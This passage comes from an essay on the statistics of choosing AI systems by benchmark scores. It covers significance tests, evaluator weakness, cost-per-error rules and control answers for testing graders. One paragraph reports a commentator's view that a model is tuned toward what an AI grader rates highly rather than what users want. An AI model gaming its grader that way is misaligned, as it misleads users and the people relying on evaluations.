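Checking whether one system's score falls outside the other's interval leads to the opposite mistake, because it ignores the error in the first score. D's 88.5% lies below A's interval, but the p-value for the gap between the two scores is 0.07. Calculating an interval for the gap is safer.

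A second problem is that comparing more pairs of systems produces more false alarms. Five systems form 10 pairs, and ten systems form 45. If ten systems were equally good, testing all 45 pairs at the 5% level would still produce about two false alarms on average. Holm's correction guards against this by sorting the p-values and comparing the smallest with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44 and so on, stopping at the first one that fails. In the insurer's table, only A and E have a p-value below 0.05, and their 0.02 is above the corrected threshold of 0.05/10, or 0.005. The 200 tasks therefore don't reliably separate any pair in the table. If the insurer had decided before seeing the scores to compare only A and E, it would not need the correction.

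How many of Cuadron and Gupta's 45 pairs count as separated depends considerably on the method. The first row below is a count from their published intervals, and they report the other three.

| Method | Pairs separated (of 45) |
|---|---|
| Non-overlapping 95% intervals | 16 |
| Fisher's test (totals only) | 20 |
| McNemar's test (paired) | 26 |
| McNemar's test with Holm's correction | 17 |

After the correction, Opus 5.5's lead over Opus 5 is no longer significant. Among seven models scoring between 45.4% and 51.8%, McNemar's test finds a significant difference in only 2 of 21 pairs, and neither difference remains significant after the correction. This benchmark has a strict evaluator and a gap of 28.6 points between the best and worst models, whereas the insurer's whole table spans 6.8 points.

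Cuadron and Gupta also note that their "predecessor calculations" need revision before they can support claims about significance. They probably mean their comparisons with earlier benchmarks, for which they had only the published totals, because in the same passage they recommend paired results for their own benchmark. They cite Liu and colleagues, who found that the top thirty entries on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, span 8.8 points, and that McNemar's test shows no significant difference within any of the 29 pairs of adjacent entries.

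### How many tasks a gap needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real gap of a given size. For 80% power at the 5% level, with independent errors, the number of tasks per system is approximately:

n ≈ 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the 5% significance level and 0.84 for 80% power. With reported scores of 93.6% and 91.9%, the insurer needs about 3,640 tasks per system to detect the difference between A and B. With a perfect evaluator, the scores would be 80% and 70%, and about 290 tasks per system would be enough. With 200 tasks per system, the power is about 64% with the perfect evaluator and about 10% with the weak one.

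The weak evaluator shrinks the gap almost sixfold, which alone would multiply the number of tasks needed by 35. The factor is only about 12.5 because scores near 100% vary less than scores near 75%. This lower variation makes each score look precise, but the gap has shrunk far more than the noise.

Cuadron and Gupta's data allow a rough estimate of how a weak evaluator would affect a real benchmark. In a separate experiment, they had the ten models review finished code for single requests. Seven of the models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations, and J was at most 0.15 for all ten. Suppose a reviewer that accepts 95% of correct work and 80% of wrong work had graded the 280 chains in place of the hidden tests. The gap between the best and worst models would shrink from 28.6 points to 4.3, with a p-value of about 0.12 in an unpaired test. This is only an illustration, because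 judging whole chains is a different task from reviewing single requests. It suggests, however, that such a reviewer could leave no statistically significant differences between the models in the table.

An LLM judge may cost far less than a twelfth as much per answer as an expert, which is a reason to keep the weak evaluator and add tasks. This works if the judge's error rates are the same for every system and thousands of suitable tasks are available.

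### Separability

A buyer may also want to know how well a benchmark distinguishes systems in general. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring this by separability, the share of system pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. The paper also introduced Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 demanding prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two answers. In Arena-Hard-Auto, an LLM judge compares each system's answers with those of a fixed baseline model.

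Li and colleagues calculated separability for the 190 pairs formed by 20 leading models of early 2024. It was 87.4% (about 166 pairs) on Arena-Hard-Auto and 22.6% (about 43 pairs) on MT-Bench. Arena-Hard-Auto has more prompts, harder prompts and a different scoring method, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered most. The models are also long out of date.

Like all overlap rules, separability misses some real differences. Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark has a separability of 36% (16 of 45 pairs), but the paired test separates 58% of the pairs. Separability also depends on which systems are compared, since adding a few very poor ones raises it without making the benchmark better at distinguishing the good ones.

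A benchmark with low separability can evidently still get the order roughly right, even though its results don't establish the order of most pairs. Li and colleagues compared the benchmarks' rankings with the votes on Chatbot Arena using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 100% for identical orders. MT-Bench reached 89.9%, not far below Arena-Hard-Auto's 93.2%, although it separated only about a quarter as many pairs.

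### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues also turned the first condition of their definition of saturation, that the top systems are statistically indistinguishable, into a number. They take the gap between the first and the fifth system, divide it by its standard error to get R, and calculate:

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 if the gap is zero and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call values of at least 0.7 high and values of at least 0.9 very high. Of their 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

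These figures depend heavily on an adjustment to the sample size. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of tasks n with n^α, where α is 0.5 by default, so a benchmark with 1,000 tasks counts as having about 32. They do this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen tasks to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have tiny standard errors and very low index values. But larger benchmarks do measure performance more precisely. With the adjustment, top scores of 0.90 and 0.87 on 1,000 tasks give a high index of about 0.87. Without it (α = 1), the index is low, at about 0.01.

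Akhtar and colleagues publish worked examples for five benchmarks. The last two columns below recalculate them from the published figures without the adjustment.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Published index | Index without adjustment | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
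| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 | 8.7 |

The saturation labels cannot replace a significance test, with or without the adjustment. With it, LiveCodeBench counts as highly saturated although its first and fifth systems are 2.9 standard errors apart. Without it, Math-500 has low saturation, but its gap of 1.4 standard errors is not significant.

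A cautious standard error is somewhat justified here, because the first and fifth systems have the highest and lowest scores in their group, and such scores differ by chance alone. Among five equally good systems with independent errors, the gap between the highest and lowest scores averages about 1.6 standard errors and exceeds 2.7 in one case out of twenty. The usual threshold of 1.96 is therefore too low for this comparison. With a threshold of 2.7, the gap between 0.90 and 0.87 (2.1 standard errors) is not significant, and LiveCodeBench's gap is barely significant. But the default adjustment is much more cautious than this, since it makes the standard error 5.6 times larger on 1,000 tasks.

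Akhtar and colleagues tested how sensitive the index is to their choices:

| Settings compared | Rank correlation | Benchmarks that kept their level |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3 or top 5 systems | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| α = 0.5 or α = 0 (number of tasks ignored) | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| α = 0.5 or α = 1 (no adjustment) | 0.92 | 18.3% |

They conclude that the order of the benchmarks is stable and that most changes are between neighbouring levels. That seems fair, and the index is useful for telling which of two benchmarks is more saturated. The levels are much less stable, since only 11 of the 60 benchmarks kept theirs when the adjustment was removed. The claim that nearly half of all benchmarks are saturated therefore applies to one particular setting. Their finding that larger benchmarks are less saturated also needs some care, because the formula includes the number of tasks and gives a larger benchmark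 a lower index for the same scores.

The formula is meant for averages such as accuracy. Akhtar and colleagues state that Elo ratings and scores from LLM judges need their own estimates of uncertainty.

### A stable order from inconsistent verdicts

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) examined this problem on Arena-Hard-Auto in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*. They had four LLM judges compare each answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. If a judge follows this rubric, its five scores should mostly determine its verdict. The researchers used regression to measure how much of the variation in the verdicts the scores did not explain.

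| Judge | Unexplained variation in verdicts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

The judges also barely distinguished between the criteria. In one setting, most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, so a system that scored well on style nearly always scored well on correctness too.

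The unexplained part may be systematic rather than random. A judge might consistently reward something outside the rubric, such as a friendly tone, and its verdicts would then be repeatable but wrong for the purpose. Distinguishing the two would require having the same judge evaluate the same answers several times. A low figure doesn't prove that the verdicts are good either, because a judge can base its verdict closely on five inaccurate scores.

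Arena-Hard-Auto then turns these verdicts into a ranking by a method similar to the Elo ratings of chess players. It converts the five-point verdicts into wins and losses, counting a strong preference three times. It then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every system a single strength β and assumes that system i beats system j with this probability:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(βⱼ − βᵢ))

Aggregation gives each system a single strength score, so it always produces a clean ranking. After this step, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variation between systems. Feuer and colleagues argue that aggregation hides the uncertainty in the verdicts and makes the ranking look more reliable than it is.

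Their conclusion about appearances is right, but the 99.8% is weaker evidence than it seems. A system's final score combines verdicts on 500 prompts, so random errors largely cancel out, and the criteria would explain more of the variation after any kind of averaging. Feuer and colleagues also object that the Bradley–Terry model can't represent cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. That is true in general, but Arena-Hard-Auto compares each system only with the baseline, so the data can't contain a cycle, and the ranking follows the weighted win rates.

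Consistent errors are a more serious problem than random ones because averaging does not remove them. If a judge prefers long answers on every prompt, a bootstrap that resamples its verdicts will produce a narrow interval around a biased score.

### Significant gaps in the wrong order

Li and colleagues' data show that a benchmark can separate most pairs of models yet rank the models differently from people. They built two more benchmarks of 250 prompts each from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. One used demanding prompts that their method had selected, the other used random prompts, and GPT-4-Turbo judged both. The random prompts separated 75.6% of the model pairs and the selected prompts 86.7%. But the rank correlation with human preferences was only 45.5% for the random prompts, compared with 91.5% for the selected ones. Since the judge was the same, the prompts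 caused this difference. A buyer who looked only at the intervals would have trusted both rankings.

When a weak evaluator accepts one system's wrong answers so much more often that the ranking reverses, adding tasks makes the wrong ranking look more certain. Suppose the insurer's evaluator accepts 95% of E's wrong answers but still 80% of A's. E's reported score rises to 95.8%, 2.2 points above A's, although A is still the better system. On 200 tasks this lead is about one standard error, and a careful reader would call it a tie. On 5,000 tasks it is almost five standard errors, with a p-value of about one in a million.

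## What follows from choosing the cheapest of the tied systems

When scores don't reliably separate the systems, buyers often choose the cheapest. That is the best buy if the systems are equally good and don't differ in something else that matters, such as speed or data protection. But tied scores are poor evidence of equal quality. The test may have been too small to detect a difference, or a weak evaluator may have shrunk a large difference to almost nothing.

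In the invented example of the insurer, choosing E over A saves $49,000 on 100,000 questions but produces 60,000 wrong answers instead of 20,000. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a wrong answer costs the insurer, which isn't in a table of scores and prices.

### When paying more is waste

There is good evidence that buyers can pay far too much for AI systems. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) re-ran published coding agents, which combine a language model with software that calls it repeatedly and lets it use tools. They compared the agents with a much simpler method on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems graded by running tests. The simple method called a model up to five times, with a little more randomness each time, until its code passed the example tests supplied with the problem. They found no significant difference in accuracy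 between this method and the best published agent. One of the agents, LATS, cost more than 50 times as much as the simple method.

This is also a statistical tie, so it doesn't prove that the methods are equally accurate. But a program checked the answers, and someone who wants to pay 50 times as much should be able to show what they gain by it.

*AI Agents That Matter* also distinguishes researchers, who want to know which ideas improve a model, from buyers, who want to know which system to use. It recommends that buyers compare accuracy with current prices in dollars. Substitutes for price, such as the number of active parameters (those a model uses on each request), can mislead buyers. In June 2024, Mixtral 8x7B cost twice as much as Llama 2 13B at one provider, although the two have about the same number of active parameters.

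The same group later applied this approach on a larger scale in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), running 9 models on 9 benchmarks and plotting accuracy against cost. The most expensive model was on the Pareto frontier in only one benchmark. A system is on this frontier if no other system is both cheaper and at least as accurate. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, two combinations of model and agent software differed in accuracy by two percentage points, but one cost $171 to run and the other $1,577.

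A frontier rules out systems that cost more than another without scoring higher, but it usually leaves several to choose from. For example, *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) found four systems on its frontier of factual accuracy and cost. All five of the insurer's systems are on the frontier, because each more expensive system also scores higher. The weak evaluator keeps all five there but makes the better systems look like poor value. Moving from B to A costs an extra 30 cents a question, which is 3 cents for each additional point of true success rate but almost 18 cents for each additional point of reported score.

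Some ways of saving money also rely on the evaluator after a system has been bought. Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 experiments included an escalation method, which started with a cheap model and moved to more expensive ones only if the code failed the example tests. It was more accurate than one of the published agents at less than half the cost. Suppose the insurer does the same, sending every question to E and passing it on to A only if the evaluator rejects E's answer, and that A can answer everything E can. With a perfect evaluator, 80% of the answers would be right, as with A alone, but at 31 cents a question instead of 50. With the insurer's evaluator, only 13.2% of the questions would reach A, so the price would fall to 7.6 cents, but just 48% of the answers would be right. The insurer would do better to use C for every question, since C would answer 60% correctly for 8 cents each.

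### Three selection rules

The simplest way to choose on price is to set a minimum score and buy the cheapest system that reaches it. With a minimum of 85%, the insurer buys E, which is right 40% of the time. A system needs to be right only about 29% of the time to reach that score, because the evaluator accepts 80% of wrong answers. If the insurer raises the minimum to 90%, it buys C instead, which is right 60% of the time.

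A more statistical rule is to buy the cheapest system that does not score significantly below the leader. The choice then depends on the size of the test. If the scores come out exactly as in the insurer's table, an unpaired test at the 5% level gives these results:

| Number of tasks | System chosen | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 145 | E | 40% |
| 145 to 240 | D | 50% |
| 240 to 490 | C | 60% |
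| 490 to 1,790 | B | 70% |
| Above 1,790 | A | 80% |

So the insurer would buy B after a test with 1,000 tasks, D after one with 200 and E after one with 100. The systems are the same each time, but a smaller test makes more of them look tied, so the insurer picks a cheaper one. This gives anyone who wants to justify a cheap system a reason to use fewer tasks. With a perfect evaluator, the insurer would buy B after 100 tasks and A after any number above about 140.

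A third option is a weighted sum, which is common in procurement. Suppose the insurer weights quality at 80% and price at 20%. It uses the reported score as the quality points and awards price points for the saving relative to A, with 100 points for a free system.

| System | Quality points | Price points | Weighted total | Total with true success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93.6 | 0 | 74.9 | 64.0 |
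| B | 91.9 | 60 | 85.5 | 68.0 |
| C | 90.2 | 84 | 89.0 | 64.8 |
| D | 88.5 | 94 | 89.6 | 58.8 |
| E | 86.8 | 98 | 89.0 | 51.6 |

D wins, although half of its answers are wrong. Quality has four times the weight of price, but the systems' quality scores differ so little that they can change the total by at most 5.4 points, while price can change it by 19.6. For A to win, quality would need a weight of more than 97%. If the true success rates were used as the quality scores, 86% would be enough.

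Some buyers stretch the scores on each criterion so that the best system gets 100 points and the worst gets 0. This undoes the compression if the evaluator has the same error rates for every system. A would then win at 80 to 20. But stretching also magnifies noise, so five equally good systems would be spread from 0 to 100. The result also depends on which system is the worst in the table.

### What a wrong answer costs

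None of these rules takes into account what a wrong answer costs. If each undetected error costs the buyer L dollars on average, the expected cost of a system per task is:

price + L(1 − θ)

where θ is the true success rate. The buyer should choose the system for which this sum is lowest. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, propose a more general version. They call L the price of error, meaning the amount a user would pay to avoid one mistake, and add prices for waiting time and for questions that a system declines to answer.

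Suppose a wrong answer costs the insurer $5 on average, for example because one in 200 leads to a dispute that costs $1,000. The table compares the true expected cost with the cost the insurer would calculate if it mistook the reported score for the true success rate.

| System | Price per task | True expected cost | Expected cost from reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.50 | $1.50 | $0.82 |
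| B | $0.20 | $1.70 | $0.61 |
| C | $0.08 | $2.08 | $0.57 |
| D | $0.03 | $2.53 | $0.61 |
| E | $0.01 | $3.01 | $0.67 |

C looks better on the reported scores, but A is the cheapest system once the cost of errors is included. On a hundred thousand questions, C's lower price saves the insurer $42,000, but its 20,000 additional wrong answers cost $100,000, leaving the insurer $58,000 worse off than with A.

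This follows from the formula for the reported score, p = f + Jθ, where J = a − f. The share of answers that the evaluator rejects is:

1 − p = (1 − a) + J(1 − θ)

The expected cost based on the reported score is therefore:

price + L(1 − p) = price + JL(1 − θ) + L(1 − a)

The last term is the same for every system, so it doesn't affect the choice. The remaining terms are the true expected cost with L replaced by JL. A buyer who relies on the reported scores therefore chooses as if each error cost J times its real cost. With J at 0.17, the insurer treats a $5 error as an 85-cent error.

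The next table shows the range of error costs for which each system is the best choice and the range for which the insurer would choose it based on the reported scores.

| System | Best choice if an error costs | Chosen from reported scores if an error costs |
|---|---|---|
| E | less than $0.20 | less than $1.18 |
| D | $0.20 to $0.50 | $1.18 to $2.94 |
| C | $0.50 to $1.20 | $2.94 to $7.06 |
| B | $1.20 to $3.00 | $7.06 to $17.65 |
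| A | more than $3.00 | more than $17.65 |

E is the right choice if an error costs less than 20 cents. Errors could cost that little if the answers are only suggestions that the insurer's staff can dismiss at a glance. A weak evaluator also does no harm if errors are so expensive that the buyer would choose A anyway. If the cost of an error falls between these two levels, a buyer who relies on the weak evaluator chooses a cheaper system than the costs justify.

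If the insurer knew J, it could correct for this by dividing L by J and using the result, $29.41, with the reported scores. This works only if the evaluator has the same error rates for every system. In Han and colleagues' study, some judges ranked the worst system first, and no single correction would have helped with them.

L is hard to estimate, but even a rough figure can be enough to choose between the systems. In their example of medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson take $500,000 as the average cost of a malpractice suit. They assume that there is one suit per 100,000 diagnoses, that two thirds of suits involve a genuine error, and that one diagnosis in a hundred is wrong. A diagnostic error then costs 500,000 × (2/3) × (1/100,000) / (1/100), or about $333. This counts only the payouts and leaves out harm to patients who never sue, so it probably far understates the total damage.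 Even a tenth of it would be well above the $3 at which A becomes the best choice in the insurer's example.

In Zellinger and Thomson's experiments on hard mathematics questions, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were worth their higher price once an error cost more than one cent. When they also priced waiting time at $10 a minute, the threshold rose to $10 per error. They conclude that organisations automating meaningful work should typically use the most powerful model available, because errors are likely to cost far more than running the model.

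This advice is incomplete for a buyer whose table of scores is flat. Zellinger and Thomson assume a mechanism that identifies errors, which is reasonable for mathematics questions with known answers. A buyer with a weak evaluator needs another way to find out which model is the most powerful. Price is an unreliable guide, because the most expensive model in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* was rarely on the frontier.

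The formula also treats all errors as equally expensive. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* points out that web benchmarks give zero both to an agent that declines a task and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. If B mostly fails by referring the customer to a human, while A fails by giving confident, false answers, L should be higher for A, and B could be the better choice despite its lower success rate.

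### The rule in use at Fronset

*When LLM Score Bands Overlap, Buy the Cheapest Model in the Group* advises buyers to find the top-scoring model, collect every model whose uncertainty band overlaps the leader's, and use the cheapest of them. Its publisher, Fronset, benchmarks language models on tasks such as writing promotional posts and sorting content. Fronset also sells a service that uses the scores to send requests to different models, so it has a commercial interest in the matter. For one kind of post, five models scored between 8.7 and 8.77 out of 10, while their prices ranged from $0.0008 to $0.17 per run.

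Fronset recommends paying more when the bands don't overlap, as on the title task, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 8.75 and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 7.63. It warns that a tie on one task doesn't imply a tie on another. It also tells buyers to check how often a model returns an answer, since GPT-6 Sol scored 9.15 on the title task but answered only 10% of the time.

But overlapping bands are a poor test for a tie. Fronset's *Scores You Can — and Cannot — Trust Yet* (2026) describes the bands as 95% confidence intervals, so the table uses them to calculate an interval for the gap in each of three pairs that Fronset calls ties, assuming independent errors. The third column gives Claude Opus 5.5's score minus the cheaper model's. The last two pairs come from Fronset's *When Paying More for a Model Stops Buying a Better Score*.

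| Task | Scores | Gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotional posts | Opus 5.5: 8.75 ± 0.35; Sonnet 5.5: 7.98 ± 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.18 to 1.36 |
| Relevance of a set of content | Opus 5.5: 6.18 ± 0.40; Haiku 5.5: 5.95 ± 0.39 | 0.23 | −0.33 to 0.79 |
| Consistency of claims | Opus 5.5: 8.60 ± 0.24; Sonnet 5.5: 8.69 ± 0.26 | −0.09 | −0.44 to 0.26 |

The evidence for a tie differs across the three tasks. On promotional posts, Opus scored significantly higher than Sonnet (a gap of about 2.6 standard errors, p ≈ 0.01), although the result would just miss significance after a correction for all six pairs among the four models that Fronset calls tied. On relevance, the data are compatible with Opus being clearly better or slightly worse. Fronset nevertheless concludes that the two models are tied, "so the higher price buys nothing". The consistency task is the only one with decent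 evidence that the cheaper model scores about as well. Opus costs $0.36 per run on that task, and Sonnet costs $0.03.

Wide bands make cheaper models more likely to be chosen under this rule, as a small test does in the insurer's example. Fronset wrote in September that it ranks a model on a task only once the band is within ±0.2, and that 74% of its model-task combinations did not meet this standard. The two bands for promotional posts do not meet it either.

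The quality of the evaluators is harder to assess. The fullest description is DTP LLM Benchmark's *Methodology*, apparently from an earlier version of the same site, since both are linked to KAPUA Labs. It lists 12 LLM judges, all of which rate every answer from 0 to 10. The benchmark then adjusts the scores for each judge's strictness, which corrects for leniency but can't restore gaps that an insensitive judge has shrunk. The description mentions neither reference answers nor a comparison with human ratings.

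That doesn't make the judges weak, and there is some evidence that they do distinguish between answers. In Fronset's *Benchmark Results and Evaluation Scores* (2026), the top two answers tied in 97.2% of cases when the task was to identify a language. They tied in only 8% of cases in one version of a task to suggest topic areas for content, where the median gap between them was 1.9 points. On another version of that task, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 3.84. So the judges don't give high scores to everything, and identifying a language may be easy for current models. But a spread in scores doesn't by itself show that the judges prefer the better answers.

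DTP LLM Benchmark's *Cheapest LLM that's good enough* (2026) also uses a relative minimum score. It recommends the cheapest model that reaches 95% of the best model's score, and reports that this typically saves more than 90% of the cost. In the insurer's table, this rule selects C, whose reported score is 96% of A's, but C gives only 75% as many good answers. E's score is 93% of A's, but E gives half as many good answers as A. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) similarly describes mid-tier models as having 90% of flagship capability at one-sixth of the cost. Such percentages are meaningful only if a score of zero means no capability and equal steps in the score mean equal steps in quality.

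### Showing that a cheaper system is good enough

To justify the cheap choice, the insurer needs evidence that the cheaper system is at most slightly worse. It should first decide the largest difference it would accept, called the margin. It has to do this before seeing the scores, because otherwise it could choose a margin that fits the result it wants. An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than the margin in either direction, usually by calculating a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checking that all of it lies within the margin.

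A buyer only needs to check that the cheaper system isn't worse than the leader by more than the margin, since it doesn't matter if it turns out to be better. This check is called a non-inferiority test. The cheaper system passes if the upper end of the same 90% interval for the leader's advantage is below the margin. With too few tasks, the interval is wide and the cheaper system fails, so the buyer needs evidence to justify choosing it and has no incentive to run a small test.

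With a margin of 0.5 points on the 10-point scale, only one of the three ties in Fronset's data would justify buying the cheaper model. On the consistency task, the upper end of the interval for Opus's advantage is about 0.2 points, so Sonnet would pass. On the relevance task it is about 0.7 points, so Haiku would fail. On promotional posts it is about 1.3 points, so Sonnet would clearly fail.

Under the error-cost formula, a cheaper system is worth buying if its true success rate is lower by less than the price difference divided by L. For A and B the price difference is 30 cents, so with L at $5 the insurer can accept a difference of up to 6 percentage points. B's true success rate is 10 points lower, so A is the better buy.

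The margin applies to true quality, but the insurer only has reported scores. With a J of 0.17, a margin of 5 true points is 0.85 reported points. If the insurer overlooks this and allows 5 reported points, C would pass with enough tasks, because its reported score is 3.4 points below A's, although its true success rate is 20 points lower. A margin of 7 reported points would also let E pass.

Such a small margin also requires a very large test. If a cheaper system really is as good as A, giving it an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 5 true points would take about 790 tasks per system with a perfect evaluator and about 10,250 with the insurer's, assuming independent errors. Even then, the result applies to true quality only if the evaluator treats both systems alike, so the insurer should first test the evaluator with controls (answers or systems of known quality).

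### The effect on sellers

If many buyers choose this way, developers have less reason to improve their systems. Suppose a developer can raise a system's true success rate by 10 points for another 30 cents per task. The improvement is worth 50 cents per task to a buyer who loses $5 on each error. But it raises the weak evaluator's reported score by only 1.7 points, so a buyer who relies on that score would pay at most 8.5 cents more per task. The developer would do better to leave quality unchanged and cut the price.

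George Akerlof described the general problem in his 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"*, with used cars as the example. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell at that price, which lowers the average quality of the cars still on sale. Buyers respond by offering even less, and in the extreme case the market collapses.

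This argument holds only if buyers have no other information about quality, which is rarely true of AI systems. A buyer can try a system on its own work, ask other users, or switch if it performs badly. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a recent commentary on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that in most of OpenAI's published charts, Anthropic's best models reach similar maximum scores, but OpenAI's models reach any given score at a much lower price. He also thinks that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader rates highly, which may not be what the user wants, and he describes user feedback as mostly negative. This is one commentator's impression, but it suggests that users notice differences that the scores don't reflect. Akerlof's argument applies better to the insurer if it buys from the table alone and rarely learns which customers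 received a wrong answer.

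## Testing the evaluator with answers and systems of known quality

A cheaper system can pass a non-inferiority test because it is good enough, or because the evaluator can't detect bad answers. Similarly, two drugs can look alike in a trial because both work, or because the trial was too crude to detect any effect. The international guideline ICH E10, which the US Food and Drug Administration published as *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), uses the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Finding a difference demonstrates this ability, but a finding of no difference is informative only if the trial could have detected one.

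One remedy is a trial in which one group receives the new drug, another a placebo, and a third a drug already known to work. A tie between the two drugs is meaningful only if the known drug beats the placebo, which shows that the trial could detect an effect.

A benchmark can also include answers and systems of known quality as controls, which are useful even when the tested systems' scores differ. A gap between AI systems may come from an evaluator that is more lenient toward the kind of mistake one system makes, whereas random assignment and blinding make it likely that a gap in a drug trial comes from the drugs.

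The FDA guideline also warns about incentives. Researchers who want to show a difference have good reason to work carefully, because most errors would hide it, but those who want to show no difference have less reason, because some errors help them. A seller who wants to present a cheap system as equal to an expensive one also has less reason to be careful.

### Building the controls

The insurer should first choose the faults that matter to it. For example, an answer might say that cover starts immediately when the policy has a thirty-day waiting period, overlook an exclusion, or give the wrong deadline for a claim. Past complaints and disputes are a good source of such faults.

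The insurer then writes answers that contain these faults. The safest way is to change one fact in a sound answer, so that the two versions have the same length, tone and layout. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), a study of LLM judges that check mathematical reasoning, uses this design with 720 solutions, each in an unedited version and four versions with different types of error. For one type, a program changes a single number between 40% and 70% of the way through the solution and leaves the final answer correct. A judge therefore can't find the fault by checking only the first or last step. The insurer could similarly put the false waiting period in the middle of an otherwise correct answer.

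Some controls should test whether the evaluator reacts to presentation, such as whether the insurer's evaluator rejects a sound answer because the wording is clumsy. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a language model rewrote answers in a more authoritative tone without changing the facts, and padded flawed answers to about twice their length. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes software that tests judges with changes that should reverse a verdict and with changes that shouldn't affect it, such as a new layout or a paraphrase.

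An expert should check the controls before anyone uses them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues examined 96 of the answers in which they had planted faults. They found that 92.2% of the 64 answers to hard prompts were invalid, but only 59.4% of the 32 pieces of creative writing were. A perfect evaluator would have accepted about 41% of the creative-writing controls, so it would have looked fairly weak. A false statement about an insurance policy is easier to verify than a flaw in a story, but a claims handler should still read every control.

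Next, the insurer mixes the unmarked controls with the systems' answers, in random order and in the same format. Human evaluators may read more carefully if they know which answers are controls. Programs and LLM judges should receive the controls through the same software, and with the same instructions and settings, as the real answers.

Finally, the insurer compares how often the evaluator accepts the faulty and the sound versions. In the invented example, the insurer writes 50 deliberately wrong answers and the evaluator accepts 40 of them. The false acceptance rate f is about 80%, with a 95% interval from 67% to 89%. A system that always gave wrong answers of this kind would score about 80%. System E's score of 86.8% is only halfway between that and System A's 93.6%.

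If the evaluator also accepts 48 of the 50 sound versions, J is about 0.16, with an interval from roughly 0.03 to 0.29. Even at the upper end, a true gap of 10 points between two systems would appear as less than 3 points.

These numbers also limit the margin in a non-inferiority test. The FDA guideline requires the margin to be no larger than the smallest advantage the known drug reliably has over a placebo, because otherwise a useless drug could pass. With the insurer's evaluator, A scores only 13.6 points higher than a system that is always wrong, so that system would pass a test with a margin of 14 reported points and enough tasks.

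Fifty faulty answers give only a rough estimate of how often the evaluator accepts such answers. If it accepts 160 out of 200, the interval around the estimate narrows to 74–85%. But ten answers can be enough to identify a very bad evaluator. If it accepts all ten, it probably rejects at most about 28% of such answers.

The intervals cover only chance variation. The insurer chose the faults and their proportions, but each system makes its own mistakes, so the insurer has to measure the error rates on real answers separately. The insurer can run the controls itself if the benchmark's makers publish the grading program or the judge's model and instructions. Otherwise it has to ask the makers to run them. If they refuse, the insurer has little reason to treat a tie on their benchmark as evidence of equal quality.

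### Why one level of control is not enough

An evaluator may reject nonsense and still accept the mistakes that separate good systems from mediocre ones. The controls should therefore cover at least three levels:

| Control | Example for the insurer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Empty or irrelevant answer | A blank reply, or advice on car insurance for a question about a burst pipe | Whether a system earns points for nothing |
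| Clearly weaker system | A small, old model, or System A without access to the policies | Whether the tasks and the evaluator together reveal a large difference |
| Sound answer with one serious fault | A correct answer except for the waiting period | Whether the evaluator detects the mistakes that matter |

Blank replies are a simple test of an evaluator, and some benchmarks have failed it. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined τ-bench, on which agents serve customers of an airline and a shop. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returns only empty replies passes all of these tasks, so it scored 38% on the airline tasks, higher than the 35% scored by an agent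 based on GPT-4o. It scored 6% on the shop tasks.

Another benchmark, WebArena, tests agents on websites. Its LLM judge accepted an empty reply on tasks whose correct answer was "N/A". Running a do-nothing agent costs almost nothing, but at least seven of the ten benchmarks that Zhu, Jin and colleagues assessed did not report a result for one.

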